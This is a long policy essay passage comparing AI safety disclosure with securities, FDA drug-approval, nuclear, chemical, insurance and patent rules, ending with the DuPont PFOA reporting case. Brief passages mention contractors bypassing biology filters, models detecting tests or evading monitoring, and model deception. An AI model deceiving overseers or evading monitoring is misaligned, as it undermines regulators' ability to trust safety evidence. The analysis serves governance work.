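The prospectus generally presents these risks as risks to the business. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". A prospectus is meant to do this, but a safety official would want to know about the people harmed. The SEC also did not judge whether the company or its models were safe. Anthropic states on the cover of the S-1 that no regulatory body has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

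Anthropic has further duties now that its shares are trading. CNA explains that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The SEC requires companies to make that determination without unreasonable delay. The disclosure covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company.

A rule that required disclosure of only material facts would miss many AI incidents. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident by whether it endangers the company's own systems or the information in them. If a Claude model broke into another firm's network, that firm would be more likely than Anthropic to have something to report, but only if it was a public company. CNA adds that a developer which sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach,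 consumer harm or effect on investors.

Investors and regulators can need different information, as an episode from April shows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get credentials for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the filters that block dangerous answers about biology. Nobody took model weights or customer data, and Anthropic closed the gap on the day it learned of it. An investor could reasonably treat this as a minor lapse, but an official relying on a safety case that assumed the filters were always on would need to know about it.

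Public statements about safety now also carry more legal weight. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe, Hindustan Times reported. If Anthropic released a model while its safety staff were warning against it, shareholders could argue that a statement like this was a half-truth. It would be harder for them to bring a case if the company had said nothing.

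### A safety result that an investor could ignore

Basic's test can also be applied to a safety evaluation. Suppose a developer estimates that its model has just under a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which is barely within the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A new evaluation then raises the estimate to one in a million.

Suppose such an event would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offering price. The annual probability has risen by about nine in ten million, which adds about $1.35 million a year to investors' expected loss, or 0.00009% of the company's value. At the offering price of $83, this is less than a hundredth of a cent per share. On these figures alone, no reasonable investor would consider the increase important.

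The result puts the estimated risk at ten times the limit in the sketch. A safety regulator using that limit would therefore not let the developer release the model unless the developer could reduce the risk or show that the new estimate is wrong.

| | Before the evaluation | After the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated annual chance of the event | Just under 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
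| Expected annual loss to investors | About $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| Result under the limit in the sketch | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

Developers do revise estimates like these. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its stated risk from misaligned models, citing recent disclosures of incidents involving model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

A defender of the investor's test could reply that the multiplication omits the most likely financial consequence, a delayed release. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to Rijo, or roughly $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have increased that by a tenth, a month's delay would cost about $570 million, some 400 times the $1.35 million. Under the SEC staff's bulletin, a small amount may also be material if it affects regulatory compliance. So an investor might need to know about the evaluation.

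This reply is correct, but it works only because someone has already set a safety limit and will enforce it. If a regulator used the investor's test to decide what developers had to disclose, the reasoning would be circular, since investors would care about a result because the regulator did. The regulator therefore needs its own reasons for treating a result as important.

The first change is that a safety regulator should count all of the harm, whoever suffers it. Investors can lose at most what they put in, while most of the damage from a catastrophe falls on people who own no shares, and insurance may not compensate them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

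The developer would also have to compare each result with the remaining margin below the risk limit, not with the size of the company. A result that adds three in a hundred million to the annual risk is unimportant for a model at one in a billion, but decisive for one at eight in a hundred million. Results that weaken the estimation method also matter, even if the estimate doesn't change. If a developer discovers that its model could tell it was being tested, the estimate may stay at just under one in ten million, but the regulator has much less reason to believe it.

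Disclosure may also need to cover the whole company, as a prospectus does, rather than one system, as a safety case does. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI rules should apply mainly to large developers as companies, as financial regulation often does, because some risks come from the developer's activities as a whole. A regulator that took this approach could require a developer to report a security weakness even if it affected no particular model's test results. But a regulator deciding on a single release would still need to know which of the company's problems affect that model.

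Finally, a safety regulator's disclosure duty would have to cover material facts even when the developer has said nothing that makes them relevant. The regulator could not rely on a rule like the one in *Macquarie*, which leaves pure omissions to the SEC and to special provisions for share offerings. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements has a similar gap. The public can't opt out of the risk from a released model the way an investor who distrusts a silent company can buy something else.

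A regulator could let developers report only material results in full and still guard against dishonest omissions by asking for an index of the omitted tests, with one line on each result. At 40 lines to a page, an index of 1,800 results would take 45 pages. A reviewer could skim it and ask for the full records of a few results that looked odd.

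## The view that everything relevant must be filed but earlier filings may be cited, as in drug approval

Even with an index of omitted tests, the developer would still choose which results to omit. Drug regulators give applicants much less choice. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) everything relevant it knows about the drug, favourable or not, but it rarely has to send the same material twice.

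### Filing once and citing afterwards

A broad duty to file stops a developer from omitting its worst results and later saying that it thought they were immaterial. The developer can still call them unimportant in its summary, but the regulator has them and can disagree. Investigators can also establish whether a developer filed a result more easily than whether it believed the result was important.

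A second copy of a test report adds no evidence, and it may not match the first. If the March report gives one failure in 40 runs and a typing error in the September copy changes this to one in 400, the reviewer has to work out which figure is right. Repetition also makes new evidence harder to find. Suppose the evidence for a model's first version takes up 1,000 pages, and each of four updates adds 100. A developer that repeats everything current in each filing will send well over 5,000 pages in total, while one that cites its earlier filings will send 1,400, and the reviewer will know which 100 pages are new in each update.

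In practice this view is close to that of UK nuclear inspectors, who also accept references and dislike needless repetition. The American drug rules are more explicit about which unfavourable facts an applicant must file and how precisely it must cite them.

### What the FDA requires

The application to sell a drug is called a new drug application (NDA). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an NDA* requires it to contain reports of every investigation of the drug that the applicant sponsored, and any other pertinent information "received or otherwise obtained by the applicant from any source". That includes experience from selling the drug abroad, studies of uses the applicant is not proposing, and published and unpublished scientific papers.

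An applicant can't keep a bad trial out of the application by abandoning it. If it has not analysed a controlled study in detail, perhaps because it stopped the study early, it must still include the protocol (the study plan) and briefly describe the results and status. It must label any interim results as interim and give an expected completion date.

The word "pertinent" leaves the applicant some discretion, but the rule removes it for the most serious events. The applicant must file the individual case report form for each patient who died during a clinical study or dropped out because of an adverse event, "whether believed to be drug related or not". This includes patients who took a placebo. Only the FDA can waive the requirement for particular studies. An AI regulator could similarly require the full transcript of every run in which a model crossed a red line, even if the developer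 blamed a fault in the test.

The FDA lets applicants leave out some data, but the agency decides which. Applicants need not routinely submit patient data from uncontrolled studies, apart from safety data. They may also omit tables of patient data from other studies if the agency agrees in advance that the tables are not pertinent to its review. The two sides can discuss this at a meeting before the application. Barring unforeseen circumstances, the FDA will not then ask for those tables during the review.

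The duty to file continues while the FDA is reviewing the application. The applicant must send a safety update after four months, another if it resubmits after the FDA declines to approve the drug, and others whenever the agency asks.

The FDA can also check an application against what it already knows. Before testing a drug on people, a company files an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the first IND submission should focus on the overall plan and the protocols for specific human studies, and amendments with new protocols should build logically on it. The FDA therefore often learns of a trial before anyone knows the result, and a reviewer can notice if that trial is missing from the new drug application (NDA).

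AI regulators have no comparable list. A developer runs many tests while it trains a model, some of them informal, and could describe an unwelcome result as part of debugging. A duty to file all evaluations would probably work only if developers also had to register the main ones before running them.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company wants to sell a tablet for high blood pressure. Two years ago it filed an animal toxicity study in its investigational new drug application (IND). It has since completed six trials in people and stopped a seventh early. Another firm supplies the active ingredient and keeps the manufacturing process secret.

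The company first meets the FDA and agrees on which tables to leave out. On the application form, it lists the number of every IND, master file and other application it refers to. It cites the earlier file for the toxicity data, giving the name, reference number, volume and page number in the agency's records, rather than resubmitting the data. It then adds the trial reports, including one on the trial it stopped, and writes new summaries of both the old and the new evidence.

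| Material | What the application contains | Where the FDA finds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Animal study from two years ago | An exact citation, and a discussion in the new summaries | The company's IND |
| The supplier's manufacturing process | A citation, with the supplier's signed authorisation | The supplier's master file |
| Six completed trials and one stopped early | Reports on all seven | The application |
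| Tables the FDA agreed to leave out | Nothing | The company's own records, if the FDA asks |
| The drug's overall safety | A new summary of all the evidence | The application and the filings it cites |

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires each technical section of the review copy to be bound with a copy of the overall summary, so a chemist checking the manufacturing process also receives an account of the side effects. A separate archival copy contains the whole application.

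Some information must be filed twice. The statistical section must include a copy of the trial analyses and the safety summary, which are already in the clinical section. The statistician and the doctor reviewing the application need the same facts for different purposes, and the FDA evidently prefers duplication to the risk that one of them misses something.

None of this guarantees that officials understand what they receive, and US courts have had to decide whether companies fully informed the FDA about a drug's risks.

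### Why a citation can't replace the summary

If the company had filed each trial with the FDA when the trial ended, it might ask why it has to write a summary instead of listing six references.

Suppose each of the six trials gave 500 people the tablet and 500 a placebo, and two people taking the tablet suffered liver injuries in every trial. In the placebo groups, one person was injured in each of two trials and nobody was in the other four. Two injuries to none is weak evidence of harm, because even if the tablet were harmless, both injuries would fall in the same group half the time. But the six trials together had 12 injuries with the tablet and two with the placebo. If the tablet were harmless, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

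The rule requires the applicant to write an integrated summary of all available information about the drug's safety, including relevant animal data and, where appropriate, studies of related drugs. Six references would give the FDA all the numbers but leave its reviewers to find the pattern themselves. The summary must also break the data down by gender, age and race, which can reveal a danger to a group too small to stand out in any one trial. A second integrated summary covers effectiveness, and a third explains why the benefits exceed the risks under the conditions on the label. The overall summary must combine everything into "a well-structured and unified document".

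The rule doesn't expressly forbid an applicant from citing earlier filings within these summaries, and its provision on citations applies to the overall summary as well as the technical sections. But a safety summary has to cover the newest evidence together with the old, which an earlier filing can't do, and a list of references wouldn't summarise anything. An applicant can still combine a new summary with references. Under the requirements for the section on children, for example, the applicant writes an integrated summary of the evidence and refers to the full descriptions of the studies elsewhere in the application.

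An AI developer could do the same by citing the March transcripts in its September safety case and explaining what all the tests so far imply about the September model. This would make bad results harder to explain away, because a developer would have more trouble calling three failed runs flukes in a single paragraph than calling them flukes one at a time in separate filings.

### Relying on another company's confidential filing

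The supplier in the example does not want the tablet company to learn its manufacturing process, but the FDA needs to see it. The supplier can therefore put the information in a drug master file and send it directly to the agency. According to FDA's *Drug Master Files Guidelines*, companies generally create these files so that someone else can refer to the contents without seeing them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug master files* (2012) also allows a file's holder to use it for its own applications.

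The supplier gives its customer a letter of authorisation, and must keep in the file a list of everyone it has authorised. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug master files*, the list must identify, by volume and page number, the information each may incorporate. The supplier can limit the permission to particular products.

No law requires a supplier to have a master file, and according to FDA (2025) slides, the agency can't access one without a letter of authorisation. A description of the supplier's process could therefore be in the agency's records for years before the agency uses it in a decision. If an applicant omitted the process because "the FDA already has it" but there was no letter, the reviewers would not be allowed to open the file.

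Master files might suit AI too. A data centre operator could file the details of its security once, and several developers could cite them without seeing them. A company that built a medical chatbot on another developer's model could cite that developer's confidential test records. The European Code's reference clause does not allow this, because it covers only information that the signatory itself has supplied.

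The FDA restricts the use of master files for biological products, which include many protein medicines. FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files* (2024) confirms that a company applying for a licence generally can't cite a master file for information about the active substance, its intermediates or the finished product, though it can for other information. Small changes in manufacturing can alter these products a great deal, and the FDA considers it generally impractical for an applicant to confirm their quality without complete knowledge of the process and control over it. It found that splitting the information between two files creates a risk that is "very difficult to mitigate".

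Some companies wanted the FDA to decide case by case and let them cite master files when doing so did not increase the risk to patients. The agency refused, partly because a fixed rule is more predictable and easier to administer. It accepted, however, that the risk is somewhat lower for some products. It made an exception for certain older products that already relied on master files when Congress changed their legal category, because ending that reliance could have caused shortages. Companies may also cite master files freely while a biological product is still in trials.

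The FDA objects mainly because the applicant can't read the master file, though the FDA itself can once it has the letter. The chatbot company would be in a similar position if it trained the model further on medical conversations. The regulator could look up the original developer's safety tests, but the company would not know which safeguards its training might have weakened. Under a rule like the one for biological products, it would have to see those tests to rely on them, or else run its own. A developer that cites its own earlier filings does not have this problem.

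### Citations in nuclear and chemical safety

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also lets applicants cite earlier filings. Section 50.32 of its rules, *Elimination of repetition*, allows an applicant to incorporate information from previous applications, statements or reports filed with the Commission, provided that the references are "clear and specific". The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same condition in Part 53, a newer set of rules for nuclear plants, also under the title *Elimination of repetition*. Neither rule expressly requires a page number.

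The NRC adds a condition for certain requests concerning low-level radioactive waste, where the Code of Federal Regulations' *Elimination of repetition* requires references to be "updated, clear, and specific". The word "updated" matters because a clear and specific reference can still lead to information that is no longer true.

For an underground waste repository, the NRC's *Elimination of repetition* requires copies of any cited information to be available in a public document room near the site. Without these copies, local residents could read the application but not the evidence it cites. If an AI developer's public transparency report cited a confidential filing, its readers would have the same problem.

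European law on chemical accidents deals with a slightly different problem, where several laws may require one site to report much the same facts. The Seveso directives, named after the Italian town where an accident released dioxin in 1976, require sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to produce a safety report. The second, the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), let an operator combine reports written under other laws into "a single safety report" if this avoided unnecessary duplication. The combined report still had to meet all the directive's requirements, so officials received the whole account in one document.

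The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), instead requires the authorities to accept equivalent information that an operator has submitted under other EU laws. The authorities must then ensure that the operator has met the directive's requirements. This saves the operator more work, but officials may have to assemble the account themselves, which a self-contained safety case is meant to prevent.

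When the European Union's directive on major accidents took effect in June 2015, an operator that had already sent a safety report did not have to send another if the information in it met the requirements and had "remained unchanged". If some parts had changed, the operator had to send the changed parts. Before a modification that could have significant consequences for major accidents, an operator must review the report, update it where necessary, and tell the authority. It must also review the report at least every five years and after any major accident. These conditions would transfer easily to AI, though five years between reviews is far too long.

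### One framework for two legal regimes

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, is an AI example of one document serving two laws. It is the safety framework that California requires. For the European Union, OpenAI describes it as the public summary of a separate Safety and Security Framework. OpenAI therefore avoided publishing a second document, but the AI Office still needs the fuller framework.

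OpenAI uses the term "systemic" risk to cover what California calls catastrophic risk as well, so that one text fits both laws. Its definition includes California's thresholds for deaths and damage, and its list of risks includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, which California's law does not specifically cover. This follows the logic of the 1996 Seveso rule, under which a combined report had to meet every requirement that applied to it.

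Combining the laws might make a commitment that OpenAI included for European purposes enforceable in California, because California can penalise a large developer for not following its own framework. OpenAI has limited its exposure on manipulation by calling its approach exploratory and saying that it may change substantially. A developer worried about such enforcement has a reason to write vague commitments, which are less useful to both regulators.

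The framework also treats the European Model Report and the Californian transparency report as two names for the same thing. OpenAI presumably means that it will base both on the same assessment. If it used a single document for both, it would have to either publish sensitive evidence or give the AI Office too little information.

OpenAI refers to Appendix B of its older Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. It gives no version or date for the appendix, even though it says it will continue to revise that framework. An official who follows the reference a year later may therefore find a different appendix from the one OpenAI meant. The FDA's requirements would prevent this, since a reference number and a page lead to one fixed document.

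A developer could take the same approach to the risks themselves by writing one company-wide risk report and citing it in each new model's system card. The report would cover matters common to all the models, such as how the company protects their weights and monitors what they do inside the company. Each system card would still need its own conclusion, because a new model might be able to evade monitoring that was good enough for earlier models.

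### When the model has changed since the test

The strongest objection to borrowing from drug approval is that AI models change much faster than drugs. The active ingredient in a tablet is normally the same chemical that patients took in the trials. Even so, the Code of Federal Regulations requires detailed production records for each batch used in certain studies, so that the FDA can connect the product the company tested with the one it wants to sell. An AI developer may change a model's weights, system prompt, tools and filters within a few weeks and keep the same product name. A citation to the volume and page of an earlier filing could then lead a reviewer to an accurate description of a model that is no longer in use.

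The natural reply is to require developers to explain, each time they cite an old result, why it still holds. The developer would identify the exact version it tested, list what it had changed since then, and say why those changes should not affect the result. If the new version only runs faster, the explanation might take two sentences. A developer that couldn't write a convincing explanation would have to run the test again.

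Developers should have to give more justification for citing a reassuring capability test than a worrying one. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use, because better prompting and tools may reveal more. If the March model carried out a cyberattack, a more capable successor probably can too, so the old result is still informative. A failure by the March model is weaker evidence, because its successor may succeed.

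Results from safeguard tests can go out of date because later training weakens a model's refusals or because users discover new ways around them. A test showing that the safeguards held in March is therefore weak evidence that they still hold in September, even if the model has not changed, unless the developer has also tested them against the methods users have discovered since.

A developer that cites an earlier test result can support the citation by repeating part of the test. OpenAI's framework provides for "lighter-touch" evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. The results help determine whether the Model Report needs an update. These evaluations can catch a large deterioration, but usually not a small one.

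Suppose a developer made 300 attempts to get past a safeguard in March and none succeeded. It can be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 1%. In September it makes 60 attempts on the new version, and none succeeds. If the rate had risen to 5%, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one success. If it had risen to 2%, there would have been a 30% chance of none. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the new rate is below 5%. It can't claim a rate below 1% from the September test alone, and it can add the March attempts to the total only if it has good reason to think that the two versions behave alike.

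Small updates can also add up to a large change. If each of eight updates raises a model's success rate at a dangerous task by a tenth of its previous value, no single update looks important, but the final model succeeds more than twice as often as the one the developer tested. The explanation should therefore compare the current model with the version in the cited test, however many versions came between them.

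The regulator would still rely on an explanation from a company that wants to avoid the cost of testing again. But the regulator can use the developer's version records to check a specific claim, such as that an update affected only speed, and can ask for a new test if the claim looks doubtful. If a model has changed a great deal, the developer might as well run the test again, since writing the explanation may take longer.

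## The view that what the regulator already knows may be left out

On the fourth view, a developer may leave out a fact the regulator already knows if it is undisputed and hasn't changed, since citing it would only be a reminder. An explanation of why an old test still applies is different because it gives the regulator new information. English insurance law has allowed known facts to be left out since 1766, and US patent, nuclear and chemicals rules contain narrower versions of this rule.

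### Why repetition can be worse than useless

If the officials ruling on a model already know a fact and have taken it into account, reading it again shouldn't change their decision, but it takes up their time. Suppose an office receives ten filings a year, each with 300 facts its officials already know, and an official needs five minutes to read and recognise each one. That takes 250 hours a year, or about six working weeks, away from new results. Citations take less time than full repetition, but a careful official will still open some of them, and the developer has to keep hundreds of references accurate.

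Repeating information can also mislead the regulator. Suppose an official thought there was a 1% chance that a model could help someone build a weapon, and raised this to 5% after a failed test in March. The September safety case describes the same test, and the official mistakes it for a second, independent failure. Giving it the same weight as the first would raise the estimate to about 22%, although there is no new evidence. A clear date could prevent the mistake, but is easy to miss in a long filing that describes many similar tests.

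Officials who work closely with a developer need reminders even less. If they spent the summer investigating an incident with the developer's engineers, they probably know more about it than they could learn from a two-page account.

This view assumes that the officials already know the fact being left out. A developer knows what it sent, but not who read it or whether those people are now deciding on the new model. If it overestimates what they know, it saves itself some work and may also keep a bad result from them. The exemptions in force deal with this problem in different ways, and one barely deals with it.

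### Once-only and the Paperwork Reduction Act

Under the European Union's "once-only" principle, people and companies should have to give public authorities the same information only once. The 2018 Single Digital Gateway Regulation applies the principle to certain cross-border procedures, such as getting a foreign diploma recognised. If the applicant asks, the authority handling the application obtains a document needed for the procedure electronically from the authority that holds it. The applicant can generally look at the document before deciding whether to let the authority use it.

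The official therefore still receives the diploma, so once-only is closer to incorporation by reference than to omission. The state does the copying instead of the applicant. Once-only does not cover Model Reports, but the AI Office could do something similar by attaching a developer's March report to the developer's September file. If the office let the developer leave out the March result without attaching that report, the September file would not contain the result.

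In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act makes federal agencies justify most of their forms and reporting rules to the White House Office of Management and Budget. An agency must certify that a request "is not unnecessarily duplicative" of information it can reasonably get elsewhere. Even the Environmental Protection Agency's system for reporting serious chemical risks had to go through this review, as the agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2003) announced.

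The Act limits what an agency may ask, but it doesn't let a company skip a question because the agency probably has the answer. A company that thinks a question is redundant can say so when the agency invites comments on the form. The word "unnecessarily" also allows useful repetition, such as the second copy of the trial analyses that the FDA wants for its statisticians.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea by sending each developer a form already filled in with the facts the regulator holds, and asking the developer to correct anything out of date. The developer would have little to write, and officials would have to check their own files first.

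### What an insurer knows or ought to know

George Carter was the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British trading post on Sumatra. Through his brother in London, he bought insurance against a foreign enemy capturing the fort. The French captured it in 1760, and the underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay. He complained that Carter had not told him how weak the fort was or that the French were likely to attack.

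In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), Lord Mansfield accepted that people seeking insurance must disclose the special facts that only they know, because the insurer needs those facts to calculate the risk. But he held that they need not mention what the insurer already knows, ought to know or has chosen not to ask about. Boehm, the underwriter in London, could judge the chance of a French attack on the fort in Sumatra at least as well as the governor there, and he had accepted the risk without asking about the fort's condition. The court upheld the jury's verdict for Carter.

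On this reasoning, an AI developer would not have to tell the regulator that users try to get around safeguards, since anyone regulating AI should know that, but it would have to disclose that its own filter missed 60% of harmful answers when users split up their requests.

The Insurance Act 2015 now governs business insurance in the UK. A business must make a "fair presentation" of the risk by disclosing every material circumstance it knows or ought to know. Failing that, it must give enough information to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask further questions. If the insurer does not ask about a circumstance, the business may leave it out when the insurer knows it, ought to know it or is presumed to know it.

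The Act defines these kinds of knowledge quite narrowly. An insurer "knows" something only if one of the people deciding whether to accept the risk, and on what terms, knows it. It "ought to know" something if another employee or agent knows it and should reasonably have told those people, or if the insurer holds the information and those people can readily get it. The law presumes that an insurer knows what is common knowledge and what insurers in that line of business would normally know.

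Suppose an AI regulator applied these definitions to a cyberattack result that a developer reported in March. The developer may leave the result out if the officials deciding on the September model read that report, because they know the result. It may also leave the result out if the report went to an incident unit that should have forwarded it, because the officials ought to know the result. It must disclose the result again if the report is in an archive that the officials can't easily search. The developer may not be able to tell which case applies.

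The "ought to know" rule works better for insurers than it would for regulators, because courts use it to decide who should bear a loss, while a safety regulator is trying to prevent one. A court can fairly make an insurer pay a claim after losing track of a document, since the insurer could have organised its files better. But if a regulator loses track of a document, the people harmed by the model had no control over how the regulator kept its files.

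Under the Act, a business must also make its disclosure "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". This discourages businesses from handing over a mass of documents and leaving the insurer to find the bad news, though the disclosure can span more than one document. A developer could meet a similar standard by sending the regulator its records with one clear page on what has changed since March.

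If a business's unfair presentation was neither deliberate nor reckless, the penalty depends on what the insurer would have done had the presentation been fair. If the insurer would have charged a premium of £150,000 instead of £100,000, it may pay only two-thirds of the claim. If the business acted deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can refuse the whole claim and keep the premium. A regulator has no similar way to adjust the outcome after a model has caused a disaster.

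### What is on the record in a patent application

US patent applicants must disclose information that is material to whether they deserve a patent, mostly "prior art" (earlier patents, publications and products). Under the Patent Office's Rule 56 (37 CFR 1.56), information is material only if it is "not cumulative to information already of record" or being put on record in the application. It must also either make an initial case against one of the applicant's claims or contradict an argument the applicant makes.

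Suppose an inventor claims a battery with a coating 10 micrometres thick, and the examiner already has an article describing the same coating at 50 micrometres. Another article about the coating at 50 micrometres would normally be cumulative, but one about the coating at 10 micrometres would not be, because it describes what the inventor claims.

Rule 56 refers to the record of the application under review, not to everything the Patent Office holds. An applicant who knows that a patent the office granted defeats a claim can't leave it out just because the office already has it.

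The patent office is more lenient with a continuation, a follow-on application for an invention described in an earlier one. Under its manual, the examiner is supposed to consider the information that the office considered for the earlier application, so the applicant doesn't have to list it again. This saves the applicant work, and the decision is just as well informed if the examiner follows the manual. An AI regulator could likewise let the developer of a lightly modified model omit facts it already has on file, if it made a named official responsible for reading the earlier file.

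Information can also be on file with the wrong authority. *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011) concerned Abbott's patent on a blood sugar test strip. Abbott had told the US Patent Office that skilled readers would have understood one of its earlier patents to require a protective membrane when testing blood. It did not disclose that, in a dispute over the European version of that earlier patent, it had told the European Patent Office that the membrane was optional.

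A federal appeals court used the case to limit when courts may refuse to enforce a patent because the applicant withheld information. A challenger must now generally prove that the applicant meant to deceive the Patent Office and that the office would not have allowed the claim if it had known the information. The court wanted to discourage applicants from sending examiners large numbers of marginal references to protect themselves from accusations of withholding information. It sent the case back, and the trial judge ruled against Abbott again under the stricter test.

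Leaving out a true duplicate could never fail this test, because a second copy would not have changed the patent office's decision. The American examiner had never seen Abbott's European statements, so they were not duplicates. An AI developer that describes a safeguard one way to the AI Office and another way to California would be in much the same position.

### What another nuclear rule already requires

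Under 10 CFR 50.9(b), US nuclear operators must tell the NRC within two working days about information they have identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. This duty does not apply to information that other reporting or updating rules already require them to provide, so an operator that must report a failed pump under one of those rules doesn't have to report it again under 50.9(b).

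The exemption depends on whether another rule requires the information, not on whether the NRC has received it. It is easy to apply, since the operator can read the rules and needn't guess what officials know. But an operator that breaks the other rule has no duty under 50.9(b) to report the failure. The NRC can penalise it under the other rule, but doesn't have the information in the meantime.

Letting a developer leave out information because another rule requires it to be reported is tolerable for a duty that exists mainly to catch dangers no other rule covers, but it would work badly for a safety case. A developer could leave a serious incident out of its Model Report because the Code of Practice separately requires an incident report, even if that report was late or never arrived.

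### When the EPA is "adequately informed"

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act has a stricter condition. A company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the EPA about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk. The company is exempt only if it has "actual knowledge" that the EPA Administrator "has been adequately informed".

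A company that only assumes the EPA has been informed does not have actual knowledge of it, and a partial account may not inform the EPA adequately. An AI developer could meet a similar condition by keeping the regulator's acknowledgement of an earlier report and checking that the report contained everything relevant.

The EPA has spent years working out when a report under another law can replace a notice under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). Companies had complained about duplicate reports and wanted an exemption for anything they had to report to any federal, state or local authority. The EPA's revised guidance, *TSCA Section 8(e); Notification of Substantial Risk; Policy Clarification and Reporting Guidance* (2003), exempts information on contamination if the company must report it within 90 days under a law administered by the EPA, or by a state on the EPA's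 behalf. It also exempts reports to other federal authorities about contamination at particular sites, because the EPA often works with those authorities on clean-ups.

The EPA refused to exempt information already reported under state laws, since those reports might not reach it in time. It also refused to exempt information about contaminated products already reported to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The commission deals with risks to consumers, so it could not adequately assess the dangers of the same chemical in a factory or a river. Likewise, a developer that reports an incident to a cybersecurity agency has not necessarily informed an AI regulator, even if both are part of the same government.

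The EPA was more relaxed about public information. In a 1995 draft of the guidance, it proposed exempting information that a company got from scientific journals, news reports and other federal agencies' publications. Information from some conferences would have been exempt only if a journal or database cited it within 90 days. The EPA reasoned that someone reading a news article about another company's research usually can't tell how serious the risk is. The company that did the research still had to report it. This reasoning would not justify a developer leaving its own failed test out of a filing just because a newspaper had mentioned it.

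The guidance does not bind companies, as EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* explains, but the underlying duty does. The best-known dispute over that duty concerned evidence that DuPont left unreported for almost 20 years.

### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the human body for years, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In March 1981 its supplier, 3M, told both DuPont and the EPA that a study had found eye defects in unborn rats exposed to the chemical. DuPont knew that 3M had reported the study, so it could reasonably rely on the exemption for information the EPA already had, rather than report the study again.

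DuPont then moved women to jobs with less exposure and tested the blood of employees who volunteered. A one-page record listed eight women who were pregnant or had recently given birth. Two of their children reportedly had eye defects, though one case was unconfirmed, and blood from an umbilical cord contained PFOA. DuPont did not send the record to the EPA. Later animal studies found no such defects, and EPA reviewers agreed that the way the laboratory prepared the tissue had caused the original finding in rats.

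The EPA's case therefore focused on the evidence that PFOA had passed from mothers to their unborn children. According to a list of evidence posted by EPA (2016), DuPont wrote to the agency in 1982 about the chemical crossing the placenta in rats. The agency learned of the human data only in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer for residents suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water, sent it copies of the company's documents.

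DuPont does not seem to have claimed that the EPA already knew about the human data. *TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements* (Malinowski, 2003), a letter from a DuPont lawyer to the agency, quotes the exemption but does not rely on it for the blood tests. It argues that the presence of a chemical in someone's blood is not evidence of harm, and that finding PFOA in umbilical cords was unsurprising because researchers who test for birth defects assume that a chemical will cross the placenta.

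DuPont did make a related argument, that the human data was, in patent terms, cumulative. According to a December 2005 memorandum on the settlement, posted by EPA (2013), it asserted that it had submitted similar data from laboratory animals and that the human data was "merely confirmatory".

The EPA replied that it had never had human data on this before. Its head of enforcement, Granta Nakayama, called DuPont's data "the first and only information about potential human transfer", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*. The EPA seems right, because a result in rats makes the same result in women more likely but doesn't establish that it happens or how much of the chemical reaches the child. For the same reason, a developer that has reported deception in a small research model should still report any deception it finds in the model it plans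 to release.

On drinking water, DuPont came closer to claiming that the agency already knew. Malinowski argued mainly that the levels were too low to pose a substantial risk, but added that DuPont had told the EPA about PFOA in water through filings under other laws. These included a 1981 letter about discharges into the Ohio River, a 1985 letter about groundwater and a 1990 letter about public wells in Lubeck, West Virginia.

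DuPont's filings did not cover everything it had found. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, objected in a letter to the agency that DuPont had never reported finding PFOA in tap water in Little Hocking, Ohio, in 1984 (EWG 2003). The 1990 letter concerned a different town, where DuPont had first detected the chemical in the water about six years earlier. The 2003 guidance did not apply to such old findings, and even if it had, it would not have excused a delay of that length.

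DuPont's lawyers made a different argument at a hearing in December 2004. According to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*, they said that changes to the EPA's reporting requirements between 1991 and 1996 had excused companies from reporting older water data. The EPA disagreed, but the judge had great difficulty understanding the documents that set out those changes. Regulators need to write exemptions clearly if they want companies to apply them correctly.

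In 1997, while overseeing the plant's hazardous waste permit, the EPA also asked DuPont directly for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont sent some information but left out the human blood data. At the hearing, its lawyer said the data was not known toxicological information. Under the Insurance Act, once an insurer has asked for information, a business can't leave it out because the insurer already knows it. A similar rule would have required DuPont to include the data even if the EPA had received it in 1981.

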